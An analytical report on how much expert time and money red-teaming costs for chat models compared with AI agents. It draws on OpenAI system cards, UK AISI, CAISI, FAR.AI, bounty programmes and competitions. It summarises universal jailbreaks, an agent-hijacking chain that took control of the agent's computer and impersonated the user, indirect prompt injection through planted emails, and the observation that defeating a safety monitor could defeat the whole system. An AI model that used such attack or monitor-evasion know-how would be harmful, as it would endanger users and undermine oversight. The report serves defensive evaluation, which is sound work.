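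The sixteen made 110 such submissions. They also sent in 69 that they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious about harmless requests. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after manual review that its policies allowed the content, but it doesn't report how many it fixed. There were therefore at most sixteen distinct findings above the thresholds, and fewer if some of the content was allowed or if several submissions had the same cause.

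OpenAI doesn't report this group's hours, so its hours per finding are unknown. Reviewing submissions can also take a lot of time. At half an hour per submission, reviewing all 179 would take about 90 hours, or 5.6 hours for each one that exceeded the thresholds.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got past some layers of defence but not all. That is one every 13.3 hours, or a tester cost of $800 to $2,667 each at the previous section's hourly rates of $60 for a salaried tester and $200 for an outside expert. OpenAI doesn't say how many people did the work, so these figures treat the 40 hours as the team's combined total. If two people worked 40 hours each, the figures double.

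FAR.AI found no complete bypass in 40 hours, but that is too short to conclude that none existed. A team that found complete bypasses at a steady average rate of one every 20 hours would still find none in 40 hours about 14% of the time. FAR.AI also reached two conclusions that don't appear in a count of findings. It considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat the whole system.

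UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, during which OpenAI was patching the system. The early rounds used an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards, but all seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the work began in May 2025 and continued until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 can browse the web and read connected accounts. UK AISI's testers could read OpenAI's internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. They also had versions of the main models without certain guardrails. OpenAI turned off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately, and disabled the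 system that bans suspicious accounts.

UK AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which probably include the seven universal jailbreaks. Some concerned OpenAI's configuration of the product, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testers who look only at the model's answers could easily miss such a weakness.

OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. It presents these hours as additional to UK AISI's work, so they can't be used to calculate the hours per report for UK AISI's dozen reports. Neither organisation reports UK AISI's own hours, or the time that OpenAI's staff spent on meetings and custom configurations. If six people attended twelve one-hour meetings, for example, the meetings would take 72 person-hours, more than FAR.AI's whole engagement.

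OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent would help people without a background in biosafety, but this test produced no findings from which to calculate a rate. Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, one with the agent and one without it. The published scores cover 167 quizzes. Assuming about 85 participants and eight-hour days, that is at least 680 hours of preparation for 167 hours of quizzes. The agent made no large difference to the scores. This result is useful evidence about risk, but including these hours in a red-teaming campaign's total would make its findings per hour look much lower.

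In all these tests, testers looked for dangerous information in the agent's output. Their conversations involved tools, but they could judge the result largely by reading it, as in a chat test. None of the tests measured how long it takes to make an agent act against its user.

### ChatGPT agent and hijacking

Several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff tested ChatGPT agent for prompt injection, focusing on attacks that could steal data. OpenAI withholds the details to avoid helping attackers, but it also doesn't report hours, team sizes or the number of findings, which would help attackers much less.

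OpenAI turned some of these findings into automated tests. One set used scenarios that red-teamers had identified in the visual browser. ChatGPT agent ignored the planted instructions in 95% of cases, compared with 82% and 89% for two versions of its predecessor, Operator. In a harder set, where the agent would have to fetch the sensitive data before leaking it, ChatGPT agent resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the better version of Operator. These figures exclude the product's other defences, such as filters and user confirmation requests, but they show that training on a known kind of attack doesn't necessarily eliminate it. A campaign's count of "fixed" findings may include attacks that a filter now blocks but the model would still fall for.

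The most detailed public account of a hijacking test describes one by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its team of cybersecurity and agent security specialists had early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped them understand how it worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

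CAISI initially thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other protections. After further analysis, the team combined them with an agent-hijacking attack that bypassed those protections. The full chain worked about half the time, which would barely meet the reproducibility requirement of OpenAI's later Safety Bug Bounty. CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

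If CAISI had stopped after its first assessment, it would have recorded the same two vulnerabilities and rated both as harmless. The extra hours showed that the findings were far more serious, but didn't necessarily add to their number. That number is also debatable. It is two if you count software vulnerabilities, one if you count successful attack chains, and perhaps three if you count causes, since the agent's tendency to follow the hijacker's instructions is also a weakness. OpenAI doesn't say which part it fixed. A one-day fix more likely changed ordinary software or a filter than the model's training, so the third weakness may have remained.

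The table summarises what OpenAI has published about the tests that searched for weaknesses in ChatGPT agent.

| Testers | People | Hours | Access | Findings | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety specialists | 16 | Not published | Pre-release product | 16 submissions above the risk thresholds | Fixed, or judged to be allowed |
| FAR.AI | Not published | 40 | Not described | 3 partial vulnerabilities | Not reported |
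| UK AISI | Not published | Not published | Internal policies and monitor's reasoning | 7 universal jailbreaks | All patched |
| CAISI, on hijacking | Not published | Not published | Early access, then the released product | 2 vulnerabilities, 1 working chain | Within one business day |
| Cybersecurity organisations | Not published | Not published | Not described | Not published | Not published |

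Only FAR.AI's row has both hours and findings, and only the specialists' row has a headcount.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time an expert needed to find a first universal jailbreak for each of two unnamed leading models released six months apart. The jailbreak had to get answers to requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model, because an attack that was already public worked on it. It took more than seven hours for the second, and the expert had to develop a new attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

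The difference is about fortyfold. UK AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of defence and developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It found little sign that more capable models are automatically harder to attack, and it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Times vary almost as much between kinds of request as they did between those two models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A jailbreak time is therefore incomplete without the kind of request. The published times for biological misuse can't show how long it would take to hijack an agent through a planted email.

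In a later test, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including scenarios where the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

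The six hours produced one technique that covered both single answers and agent tasks, so the time spent on the agent part alone is unknown. It is also unclear whether one person or several worked for those six hours. Three people would have spent eighteen expert hours.

The next table compares these times with FAR.AI's and shows their cost at the same two hourly rates. The costs include only the testers' time during the test.

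| Test | Kind of finding | Hours per finding | Cost at $60 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent | Partial vulnerability, biological misuse | 13.3 on average | $800 | $2,667 |
| UK AISI, earlier model | First universal jailbreak, biological misuse | 0.17 | $10 | $33 |
| UK AISI, later model | First universal jailbreak, biological misuse | Over 7 | Over $420 | Over $1,400 |
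| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 | First universal jailbreak, cyber misuse | 6, if one person | $360 | $1,200 |

The two teams measured time differently, so the table can't show whether partial vulnerabilities take longer to find than complete ones. FAR.AI's figure is an average over a fixed 40 hours, including unproductive time after the last finding, while UK AISI measured only the time to the first success. The teams also attacked different systems, and UK AISI may have had access that FAR.AI lacked.

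### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the system in response. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round before the launch in July 2026, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model seemed as capable as before, whereas an attack that made it less capable would be of little use in a task with hundreds of steps.

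OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each of these jailbreaks before the launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. "Within hours" is too vague for a cost estimate because it could mean two hours or twenty. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or rounds.

Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June and continuing for more than a month. They used a connection that behaved like the product but also showed them the safety monitor's reasoning and how the filters had classified each message. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were. Many of the testers had worked on earlier OpenAI models and reused what they had learned. OpenAI hasn't published their hours on GPT-5.6, which would in any case exclude much of the earlier work that made them fast.

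Judging the results also required agent runs. Jailbreaks first had to produce prohibited output on several example requests. OpenAI then tried the promising ones on longer tests in which the model had to find or exploit software flaws. This second stage shows whether a jailbreak works in agent tasks, and the developer, not the outside testers, bears its cost.

Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't give the hours they spent, so the result can't support even a rough estimate like the one FAR.AI's 40 hours allow. Finding no jailbreak in 5,000 hours would suggest a much lower rate of findings per hour than finding none in 50.

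One possible explanation is that Astra is harder to break. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the previous family, including over long runs. But the tests also differed. A jailbreak of Astra counted only if it unlocked prohibited behaviour, and OpenAI also measured how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved. The testers may have found lesser weaknesses that didn't qualify. They may also have had less access. OpenAI mentions feedback on which defences had blocked a message, but doesn't mention access to the monitor's reasoning, which GPT-5.6's testers could read.

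UK AISI's absence could matter even more. The institute broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, but OpenAI doesn't mention a UK AISI round in its account of jailbreak testing for Astra. OpenAI's own largely automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. So the zero from the four organisations doesn't mean that Astra had no weaknesses to find.

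Testers also tried attacks on Astra that people had found earlier. OpenAI reran known cyber jailbreaks from previous models, and none produced a qualifying exploit. For hijacking, Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Replaying old attacks takes very little time, but it isn't manual red-teaming of the new model, because nobody adapts the attacks when they fail. A person who adapted them might succeed more often.

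There seems to be no newer published figure for the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. None of the titles or summaries in UK AISI's list of red-team publications, which runs to 23 November 2026, gives a time for jailbreaking Astra or any other recent model. The list includes a September post on Astra, but it covers the model's own behaviour in simulated tasks.

### What the time to a first jailbreak measures

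Davies himself calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. It is rough partly because it depends on luck. If an expert finds jailbreaks at a steady average rate but at random moments, a single time of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere between about 2 and 280 hours (95% confidence interval). If two models were equally hard to break, the second would still take at least ten times as long as the first in about 9% of such comparisons, and at least 42 times as long in about 2%. The 42-fold gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is therefore probably real, unless UK AISI chose the pair because the gap was so large. The tenfold gap between 30 minutes and five hours is less convincing if it rests on one attempt per model.

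Experts first try the attacks they already know, which takes minutes, and start developing a new one only if those fail. The time to a finding therefore tends to be either very short or several hours. A single patch that blocks the last known working attack could raise it from minutes to hours, and the publication of a new technique could bring it back down without any change to the model.

The time also leaves out the work of building up that stock of attacks. Suppose a team spends 100 hours developing a technique, then uses it on ten models for one hour each. The average is 11 hours per model, but if the team times each test separately, it will record 101 hours for the first model and one hour for each of the others. UK AISI had been attacking models for about two years when Davies gave his talk, and he said its methods became more sophisticated each time developers improved their defences.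 A model that takes seven hours to break this year may therefore be much better defended than one that took seven hours last year.

Automation also makes findings per expert hour harder to calculate. UK AISI used both manual and automated attacks in its work on the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. An automated search that runs overnight might need only an hour of an expert's time, and a published time to a jailbreak could refer to either the full run or the expert's hour.

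Privileged access makes a test faster than a real attack. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can see why an attempt failed, while an outsider has to guess. Account bans would also slow an outsider down. OpenAI says that by the end of the work in summer 2025, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. It tested this separately by sending two days of red-teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its staff banned the testers' accounts.

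Outsiders' times are consistent with this, though they come from other models. Successful testers in Anthropic's bounty programme needed an average of at least 27 hours for each full jailbreak. Privileged access is worthwhile for a developer who wants to find weaknesses in fewer expert hours, but times measured with it underestimate how long an attacker would need. UK AISI doesn't state what access its experts had in the tests that took 10 minutes and seven hours.

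The standard a jailbreak must meet before timing stops can also vary. When UK AISI compared those two models, it required a high rate of compliance with harmful requests. When it compared developers and kinds of request, it required answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A jailbreak can meet the first standard but not the second if it makes the model comply but give inaccurate answers.

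Above all, the time to a first success doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. Testers could need seven hours to break each of two models, even if one has a single universal jailbreak and the other has fifty. A developer could fix the first model in an afternoon but might need months to fix the second. To tell the models apart, testers would have to keep looking after the first success, preferably once the developer had fixed that jailbreak.

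UK AISI ran two series of repeated test rounds, with different results. During the work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, universal jailbreaks became harder to find, and the last ones required sophisticated techniques. With GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks, often within hours, and expected to find more. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has published the hours spent on each round, which would show whether each fix made the next jailbreak slower to find.

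## Whether an hour of agent testing yields less than an hour of chat testing

There is a plausible argument that testers find less in an hour with an agent than in an hour with a chat model. It has three premises:

1. An agent trial takes more of the tester's time than a chat attempt.
2. An agent test costs more to set up.
3. An agent trial is not so much likelier to produce a finding that it makes up for the extra time and cost.

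If all three are true, agent testing produces fewer findings per hour and per dollar.

The yield per attended hour is *p*/*t*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt produces a finding and *t* is the attended hours per attempt. An agent attempt that takes four times as long as a chat attempt therefore needs four times the chance of success to match its yield. Setup cost doesn't appear in *p*/*t*, so it mainly affects the yield per dollar. The two invented campaigns in the first section had the same yield per hour, but each finding cost 3.4 times as much in the agent campaign.

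### What chat campaigns have produced

The most recent chat study with fairly complete figures is small. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities were asked to make chatbots express a common prejudice against people like them. Each had 45 minutes with a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, though one participant stopped ten minutes early. They rated 52 of their 82 attempts (63%) as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. That is one success per 17 minutes of testing, or 3.5 an hour.

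An attempt in this study was a whole conversation, averaging 6.7 turns and about 11 minutes. In one, the participant told the model to play a job interviewer who was about to belittle a candidate with a regional accent. Participants often reused a framework that worked. One participant made eight attempts, and five of them gave the model a role to play, changing only the role or the situation. The 52 successes therefore contain far fewer than 52 distinct findings. If each of the study's six prompting strategies counted as one finding, the yield would be one finding every 2.5 hours.

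The 45 minutes also exclude the training, surveys and interview that were part of each visit. Participants received $38 for the full 120 to 150 minutes, which comes to $14.62 and 46 to 58 minutes per success. A commercial red team could skip the interview but would still need to train and support its testers. Participants' distress rose sharply during the task, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them.

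An older and much larger campaign had a similar yield. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's research models. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The workers rated about 35% of their 38,961 attacks as successful, which works out to at least 3.5 successes an hour, at $4.29 to $5.43 each. Some workers repeated one request for an insulting term for a group, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult.

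At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, members of the public attacked chatbots in fifty-minute sessions, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 2,702 accepted submissions. If everyone had one full session, they spent 1,870 hours and produced 1.4 accepted submissions an hour. The three prizes, graphics cards worth $4,500 each, come to $5 per accepted submission. Some of the 21 challenges were easy, and in one, participants only had to get the chatbot to make a mistake in arithmetic.

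Professional testers have had similar yields against stronger defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers at the data company Scale AI had up to 30 minutes to obtain each of 240 harmful responses from four specially defended models. They succeeded 52% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Those averages exclude failed attempts. If one person tried each request and every failure used the full 30 minutes, testers spent 17 to 42 minutes per success. The actual time was higher, because some requests went to a second or third tester and reviewers checked the results.

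Leaving out failures can distort the figure much more than this. In another test, the same researchers had people try to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model trained to forget it. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average. But the testers spent 240 hours on 43 questions and succeeded less often than with any of the other four models, so they recovered at most 22 answers. That is an average of at least 10.9 hours per answer, about 32 times the published figure.

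Yields are lower still when strong filters protect the model and one technique has to work on many questions. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports from an estimated 4,720 hours of work. Nine of these reports, or one per 524 hours, obtained substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. In Anthropic's public contest in February 2025, entrants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had used a clearly universal jailbreak.

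Testing the latest of these systems produced the lowest yield. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions. That attack took 30 hours to find, so reporting only that time would leave out 98% of the testing time.

Chat testing yields range from 3.5 findings an hour to one finding in 1,736 hours, a factor of about 6,000. Some of that range comes from stricter definitions of a finding and some from better defences. The result of comparing agent testing with chat testing therefore depends heavily on which chat campaign is used.

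### Chat and agent campaigns side by side

The table compares these campaigns with the agent campaigns from earlier sections. The yields and several of the totals are calculations from reported figures, using the assumptions above. Empty cells mean no figure is available.

| Campaign | Unit of attempt | Kind of finding | Hours | Paid to testers | Findings per hour | Paid per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
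| **Chat** | | | | | | |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Conversation (38,961) | Harmful reply, rated by the tester (about 13,600) | At most 3,900 | About $58,000–$74,000 | At least 3.5 | $4.29–$5.43 |
| DEF CON 2023 | Conversation (17,469) | Accepted submission (2,702) | About 1,870 | $13,500 in prizes | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Li and colleagues, general harms | One request to one model (960) | Harmful answer, checked by reviewers (about 685) | | | About 1.4–3.6 | |
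| Li and colleagues, biosecurity | Question (43) | Recovered answer (at most 22) | 240 | | At most 1 in 11 hours | |
| Sharma and colleagues | Report (113) | Answers to more than six of ten questions (9) | 4,720 | $95,000 | 1 in 524 hours | $10,556 |
| Anthropic, public contest | Chat interaction (300,000) | Answers to all eight questions (4) | 3,700 | $55,000 | 1 in 925 hours | $13,750 |
| Kim and colleagues | Conversation (82) | Prejudiced reply, rated by the tester (52) | 14.8 | $760 | 3.5 | $14.62 |
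| Cunningham and colleagues | Query (198,000) | Answers to more than five of eight questions (1) | 1,736 | | 1 in 1,736 hours | |
| **Agent** | | | | | | |
| 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge | Chat with an agent (1.8 million) | Broken rule in a scenario (about 62,000) | | $171,800 in prizes | | $2.77 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Single agent turn (271,588) | Harmful action, usually concealed (8,648) | | $40,000 in prizes | | $4.63 |
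| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent | | Partial vulnerability (3) | 40 | | 1 in 13 hours | |
| Toloka, workplace assistant | Attack (at least 24) | | About 4 | $720 | | |
| *Agents of Chaos* | | Security breach (at least 10) | | | | |

FAR.AI's is the only agent campaign with a yield per hour, and its testers were trying to extract dangerous information, much as they would from a chat model. The table has no hourly yield for making an agent take a harmful action.

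The last column does not support the claim that agent findings cost more. Sponsors of the 2025 challenge paid less per success than Ganguli and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, and sponsors of the Arena paid about the same. But prizes cover only part of the participants' labour, whereas the crowdworkers also earned money for failed attempts.

### Why 63% and 3% are not comparable

Participants in Kim and colleagues' chat study succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with about 3% in the agent competitions. Much of this roughly twentyfold gap could come from differences in how the campaigns counted attempts.

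The success rate in the DEF CON exercise depends heavily on the unit counted. Graders accepted 42% of the submissions (the slides give 45%, which doesn't match their own counts), but participants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* counts 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages in total, so the success rate was 15% per conversation. If half of the messages came from participants, it was 3.3% per message sent. That is almost the same as the rate in the agent competitions, although every target at DEF CON was a chatbot.

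Kim and colleagues' result changes in the same way. Their 82 conversations contained about 550 turns, so 52 successes amount to 9% of turns. Their participants could change their wording several times within one attempt. In the Arena, each attempt gave the agent a single turn, so a participant who wanted to try different wording had to start another attempt.

The campaigns also differed in ways that no change of unit can correct:

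- **Models and defences.** Most of Kim and colleagues' participants attacked the ordinary ChatGPT service. The Arena averaged its results over 13 models, with the providers' additional filters switched off where possible.
- **Goal.** A prejudiced remark can take many forms, and participants could pursue whichever they liked. An Arena participant had to cause one specified action and usually had to keep the agent from mentioning it.
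- **Judge.** Kim and colleagues' participants rated their own attempts. In the Arena, software checked the action and a language model judged the concealment.
- **Incentives.** Kim and colleagues paid the same amount whatever happened, so participants had no financial reason to hurry. Competition prizes went to successes, which made it sensible to send many quick attempts even if nearly all of them failed.

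Measuring successes per hour removes the problem of units, but not the other differences. A success in the Arena took about 31 attempts. Nobody published how long those attempts took, but at 33 seconds each, a success would take 17 minutes, the same as in Kim and colleagues' study. Attempts averaged 32 seconds in Cunningham and colleagues' campaign and 44 seconds in Anthropic's public contest. At those speeds, an Arena success would take 17 or 23 minutes. Some of Anthropic's testers may have used scripts to send queries, which would make these times too short for purely manual work. At one minute per attempt, an Arena success would take 31 minutes, which is within the range for Li and colleagues' professionals.

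A twentyfold gap in success rates is therefore compatible with little or no gap in successes per hour.

### Whether an agent trial takes more of the tester's time

The answer depends partly on whether an agent trial is compared with a chat message or a chat conversation. A message and its reply take a minute or two. Conversations averaged at most 6 minutes for Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, about 6 at DEF CON and 11 in Kim and colleagues' study. By the earlier estimates, a full agent trial takes 9 minutes of attended time with a quick check and 25 with a fuller reading. A trial could therefore take slightly less time than a conversation or about four times as much.

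The argument is stronger if it is about feedback. A chat tester sees after each message whether the model is getting closer to complying and can change course. This matters because 92% of Li and colleagues' successful attacks on general harms took more than one turn. An agent tester who has planted an email can't adjust it while the agent is working. In the time it takes to try one version of an email, a chat tester could try several versions of a request.

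Simulated arenas remove most of this disadvantage, since the participant only has to write and send the text. But they work only for goals specified in advance. A tester looking for unexpected behaviour still has to run the whole task and read what the agent did.

On these figures, chat testing is likely to yield more per hour than full agent trials when the chat model is easy to break. To match a chat rate of 3.5 successes an hour, nine-minute agent trials would have to succeed 53% of the time. Trials of 25 minutes couldn't match it even if every attack worked, because a tester can complete only 2.4 an hour. Matching DEF CON's 1.4 an hour would require success rates of 22% and 60% respectively. Compared with chat testing of Anthropic's filtered models, where testers needed hundreds of hours per finding, agent testing would yield more even at a very low success rate.

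### Whether setup makes the difference

An agent test usually costs more to set up than a chat test, mostly because of its environment. Many of the setup costs of a chat campaign would also apply to an agent test. For their chat campaign, Sharma and colleagues considered 800 applications, invited 405 people, wrote the target questions and developed a way to grade the answers.

Setting up the test environment lowers findings per hour only if the setup hours are counted. If testers spend 40 of their 100 hours connecting email accounts, 60 are left for attacks, and findings per hour over the full 100 fall by 40%. If an engineer does that work instead, findings per tester hour don't change, and the setup appears only in the dollar cost. A campaign could therefore raise its published findings per hour by having someone else build the environment.

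The cost of the test environment can make agent findings much more expensive than chat findings, but the gap shrinks as more campaigns share the environment. In the invented example, sharing it among ten campaigns brings the cost of an agent finding close to that of a chat finding. A company testing its first agent therefore has good reason to expect more expensive findings, while a company that tests every new version in the same environment has much less reason to expect them.

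### What the agent's tools add to the tester's options

The premise about the chance of success is the weakest of the three, because tools let the tester use indirect prompt injection, which isn't possible against a chat model with no outside sources. In the 2025 challenge, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. A 25-minute trial takes about four times as long as a six-minute conversation, so a fivefold advantage would slightly more than make up for the extra time. But the two kinds of attack used different scenarios, and the direct attacks also targeted agents, not chat models, so the ratio is only a rough indication of how large the advantage over chat might be.

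Someone testing an agent can usually still talk to it as a chat model and ask for the same forbidden text. If the model behaves the same way with its tools connected, the tester has every option that a chat tester has, plus some new ones, and should find at least as much per hour by choosing well among them.

This argument could fail in practice for two reasons. A product's agent may have stronger safeguards than its chat model, in which case the old attacks stop working. FAR.AI considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. Also, testers hired to test the tools will probably spend their time on slow trials, even when a quick conversation would have revealed a weakness.

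### What each kind of finding is evidence of

In one DEF CON challenge, the model played the systems administrator of a company called AcmeCo, and the participant played an employee who had to persuade it to add them to the administrators' group. Because the target was a chatbot, a winning conversation showed only that the model would agree to add them. An agent connected to a test network could have changed the account, and the tester could have checked the list of administrators.

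The chat result doesn't show whether the agent would have made the change. It might have called the wrong tool, or another safeguard might have stopped it. To find out, the developer has to repeat the attack on an agent, as OpenAI did with promising jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. If half of the chat successes fail at that stage, each confirmed finding requires, on average, two chat successes plus the time for the agent trials. A fair comparison for this kind of harm would add the time spent on agent trials to the chat campaign's total.

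Checking an action can also be more reliable than judging a text. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers reassess 1,000 attacks, agreement on which ones had succeeded was only poor to fair. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in their programme mostly exploited the grading. Some testers rephrased a dangerous question as a harmless one, and others obtained very long answers that earned points for their length. As a result, many high-scoring answers were less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. An automated check of whether an agent sent a particular file is much less prone to such errors.

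Some harms, though, come from the text itself. If a model gives accurate instructions for making a weapon, the developer already has a serious finding, and connecting the model to an email account would add little. An agent's action in a simulated company also harms no real person. Agent findings therefore have the greatest advantage when the danger comes from what the system can do with its user's accounts.

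### An experiment that would settle the question

The 2025 challenge came closest to a controlled comparison, because participants attacked the same models directly and indirectly. But it had no condition without tools, different scenarios for the two kinds of attack, and no record of hours. A better experiment would give the same testers the same model, goals and hours under three conditions:

| Condition | What the tester controls | What counts as success |
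|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | The conversation | The model writes the exact command that would do the harm |
| Agent, direct attacks only | The conversation | The environment shows that the harm occurred |
| Agent, with planted material | The conversation and one outside source, such as incoming email | The environment shows that the harm occurred |

Comparing the first two conditions would show what testers lose through longer trials and slower feedback, and comparing the last two would show what they gain from planted material. With only one agent condition, the loss and the gain could cancel out, and tools would seem to make no difference.

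The goals would have to make sense in all three conditions. Adding someone to an administrators' group would work. Disclosing a confidential clause in a contract would also work if the researchers pasted the contract into the chat version and stored it as a file in the others. The model would also need the same filters in all three conditions, because otherwise the experiment might measure the difference between two products' safeguards.

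Testers differ so much in skill that each should work in all three conditions, in random order because people improve with practice. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants struggled at first and did much better after their first success. Each tester would also need different goals in each condition, since someone who had achieved a goal in chat could reuse the attack. Across the group, each goal would appear equally often in every condition.

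The instructions are harder to match because agent testers need to have the tools explained. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment with an AI attacker, medium-length instructions produced fewer successes than short or long ones, and explicit definitions of harm were also associated with fewer successes. An extra page explaining an email tool could therefore change the result by itself. One solution is to give everyone the same document, even though chat testers don't need the pages about tools.

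Testers should earn the same hourly wage in every condition, with no prizes that reward quick guesses. The researchers would record attended time for each stage of a trial, and keep setup hours and computing costs separate so that readers could divide them among any number of campaigns. They would rerun every successful attack several times. Someone who didn't know which condition each attack came from would then group the reproducible ones by suspected cause.

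Suppose chat testers make one distinct finding every three hours, as in the invented campaigns, and agent testers make half as many in the same time. If findings occur independently, an experiment with about 150 hours per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would produce about 50 findings from chat testing and 25 from agent testing. Three conditions would take 450 hours, or $27,000 at $60 an hour, plus the cost of the environment. If agent testers made only a quarter fewer findings than chat testers, the experiment would need about 660 hours per condition. Differences between testers would increase the hours needed in both cases.

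This experiment is practical only on a model with moderate defences, because at the rate in Cunningham and colleagues' campaign, 50 findings would take about 87,000 hours. The result might not hold for the best-defended models.

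## How the cost of the next finding changes, and when automated attacks are cheaper

The costs per finding in earlier sections are averages over whole campaigns. A developer deciding whether to pay for another week of testing needs to know the cost of the next distinct finding, which is usually higher. Suppose testers spend 200 hours on an agent and record 100 successful attacks, which they sort by suspected cause into 30 types. The average is 6.7 hours per type, or $400 at $60 an hour. But if they found 25 types in the first 100 hours, the other five averaged 20 hours each, or $1,200, and the next will probably take longer.

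### Why successes continue when new weaknesses become rare

New weaknesses can become rare even while successes keep rising in proportion to attempts, as they did in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Suppose an agent has exactly ten weaknesses, each equally likely to be behind any successful attack, and testers succeed at a constant rate. The first success always reveals a new weakness, but by the time testers know five, half of their successes are repeats. When they know nine, nine in ten successes are repeats, and finding the last weakness takes ten more successes on average. Finding all ten takes about 29 successes on average, so the last one accounts for about a third of the work.

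In practice, some weaknesses are harder to hit than others, and the rare ones take longer to find. If a weakness accounts for one in 200 successful attacks and each success takes two hours, testers will need 400 hours on average to see it once.

### Estimating the chance that the next success is new

Testers don't know how many weaknesses an agent has, so they can't do this calculation for a real campaign. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets around the problem by using only the successes so far:

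Chance that the next success is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / successes so far

This works because any of the 100 successes on the list could have come last. The last success would have been of a new type only if no other success on the list had the same type. If eight types appear exactly once, that is true of eight of the 100 successes, so the chance that the next success is of a new type is about 8%.

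Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet seen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same idea to software, treating testing as the discovery of species.

When each success has an 8% chance of revealing a new type, testers need an average of 12.5 successes to find one. At two tester hours per success, this takes 25 hours and costs $1,500, nearly four times the campaign's average of $400.

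The estimate is rough because it depends on only eight types, and ordinary counting error on that number gives a 95% interval of about 13 to 58 hours. It also depends on how the testers sort their successes into types. If a reviewer decides that four of the eight are variants of more common types, the estimate doubles to 50 hours. Neither Gray Swan competition counted distinct findings, so nobody can apply the method to their published totals.

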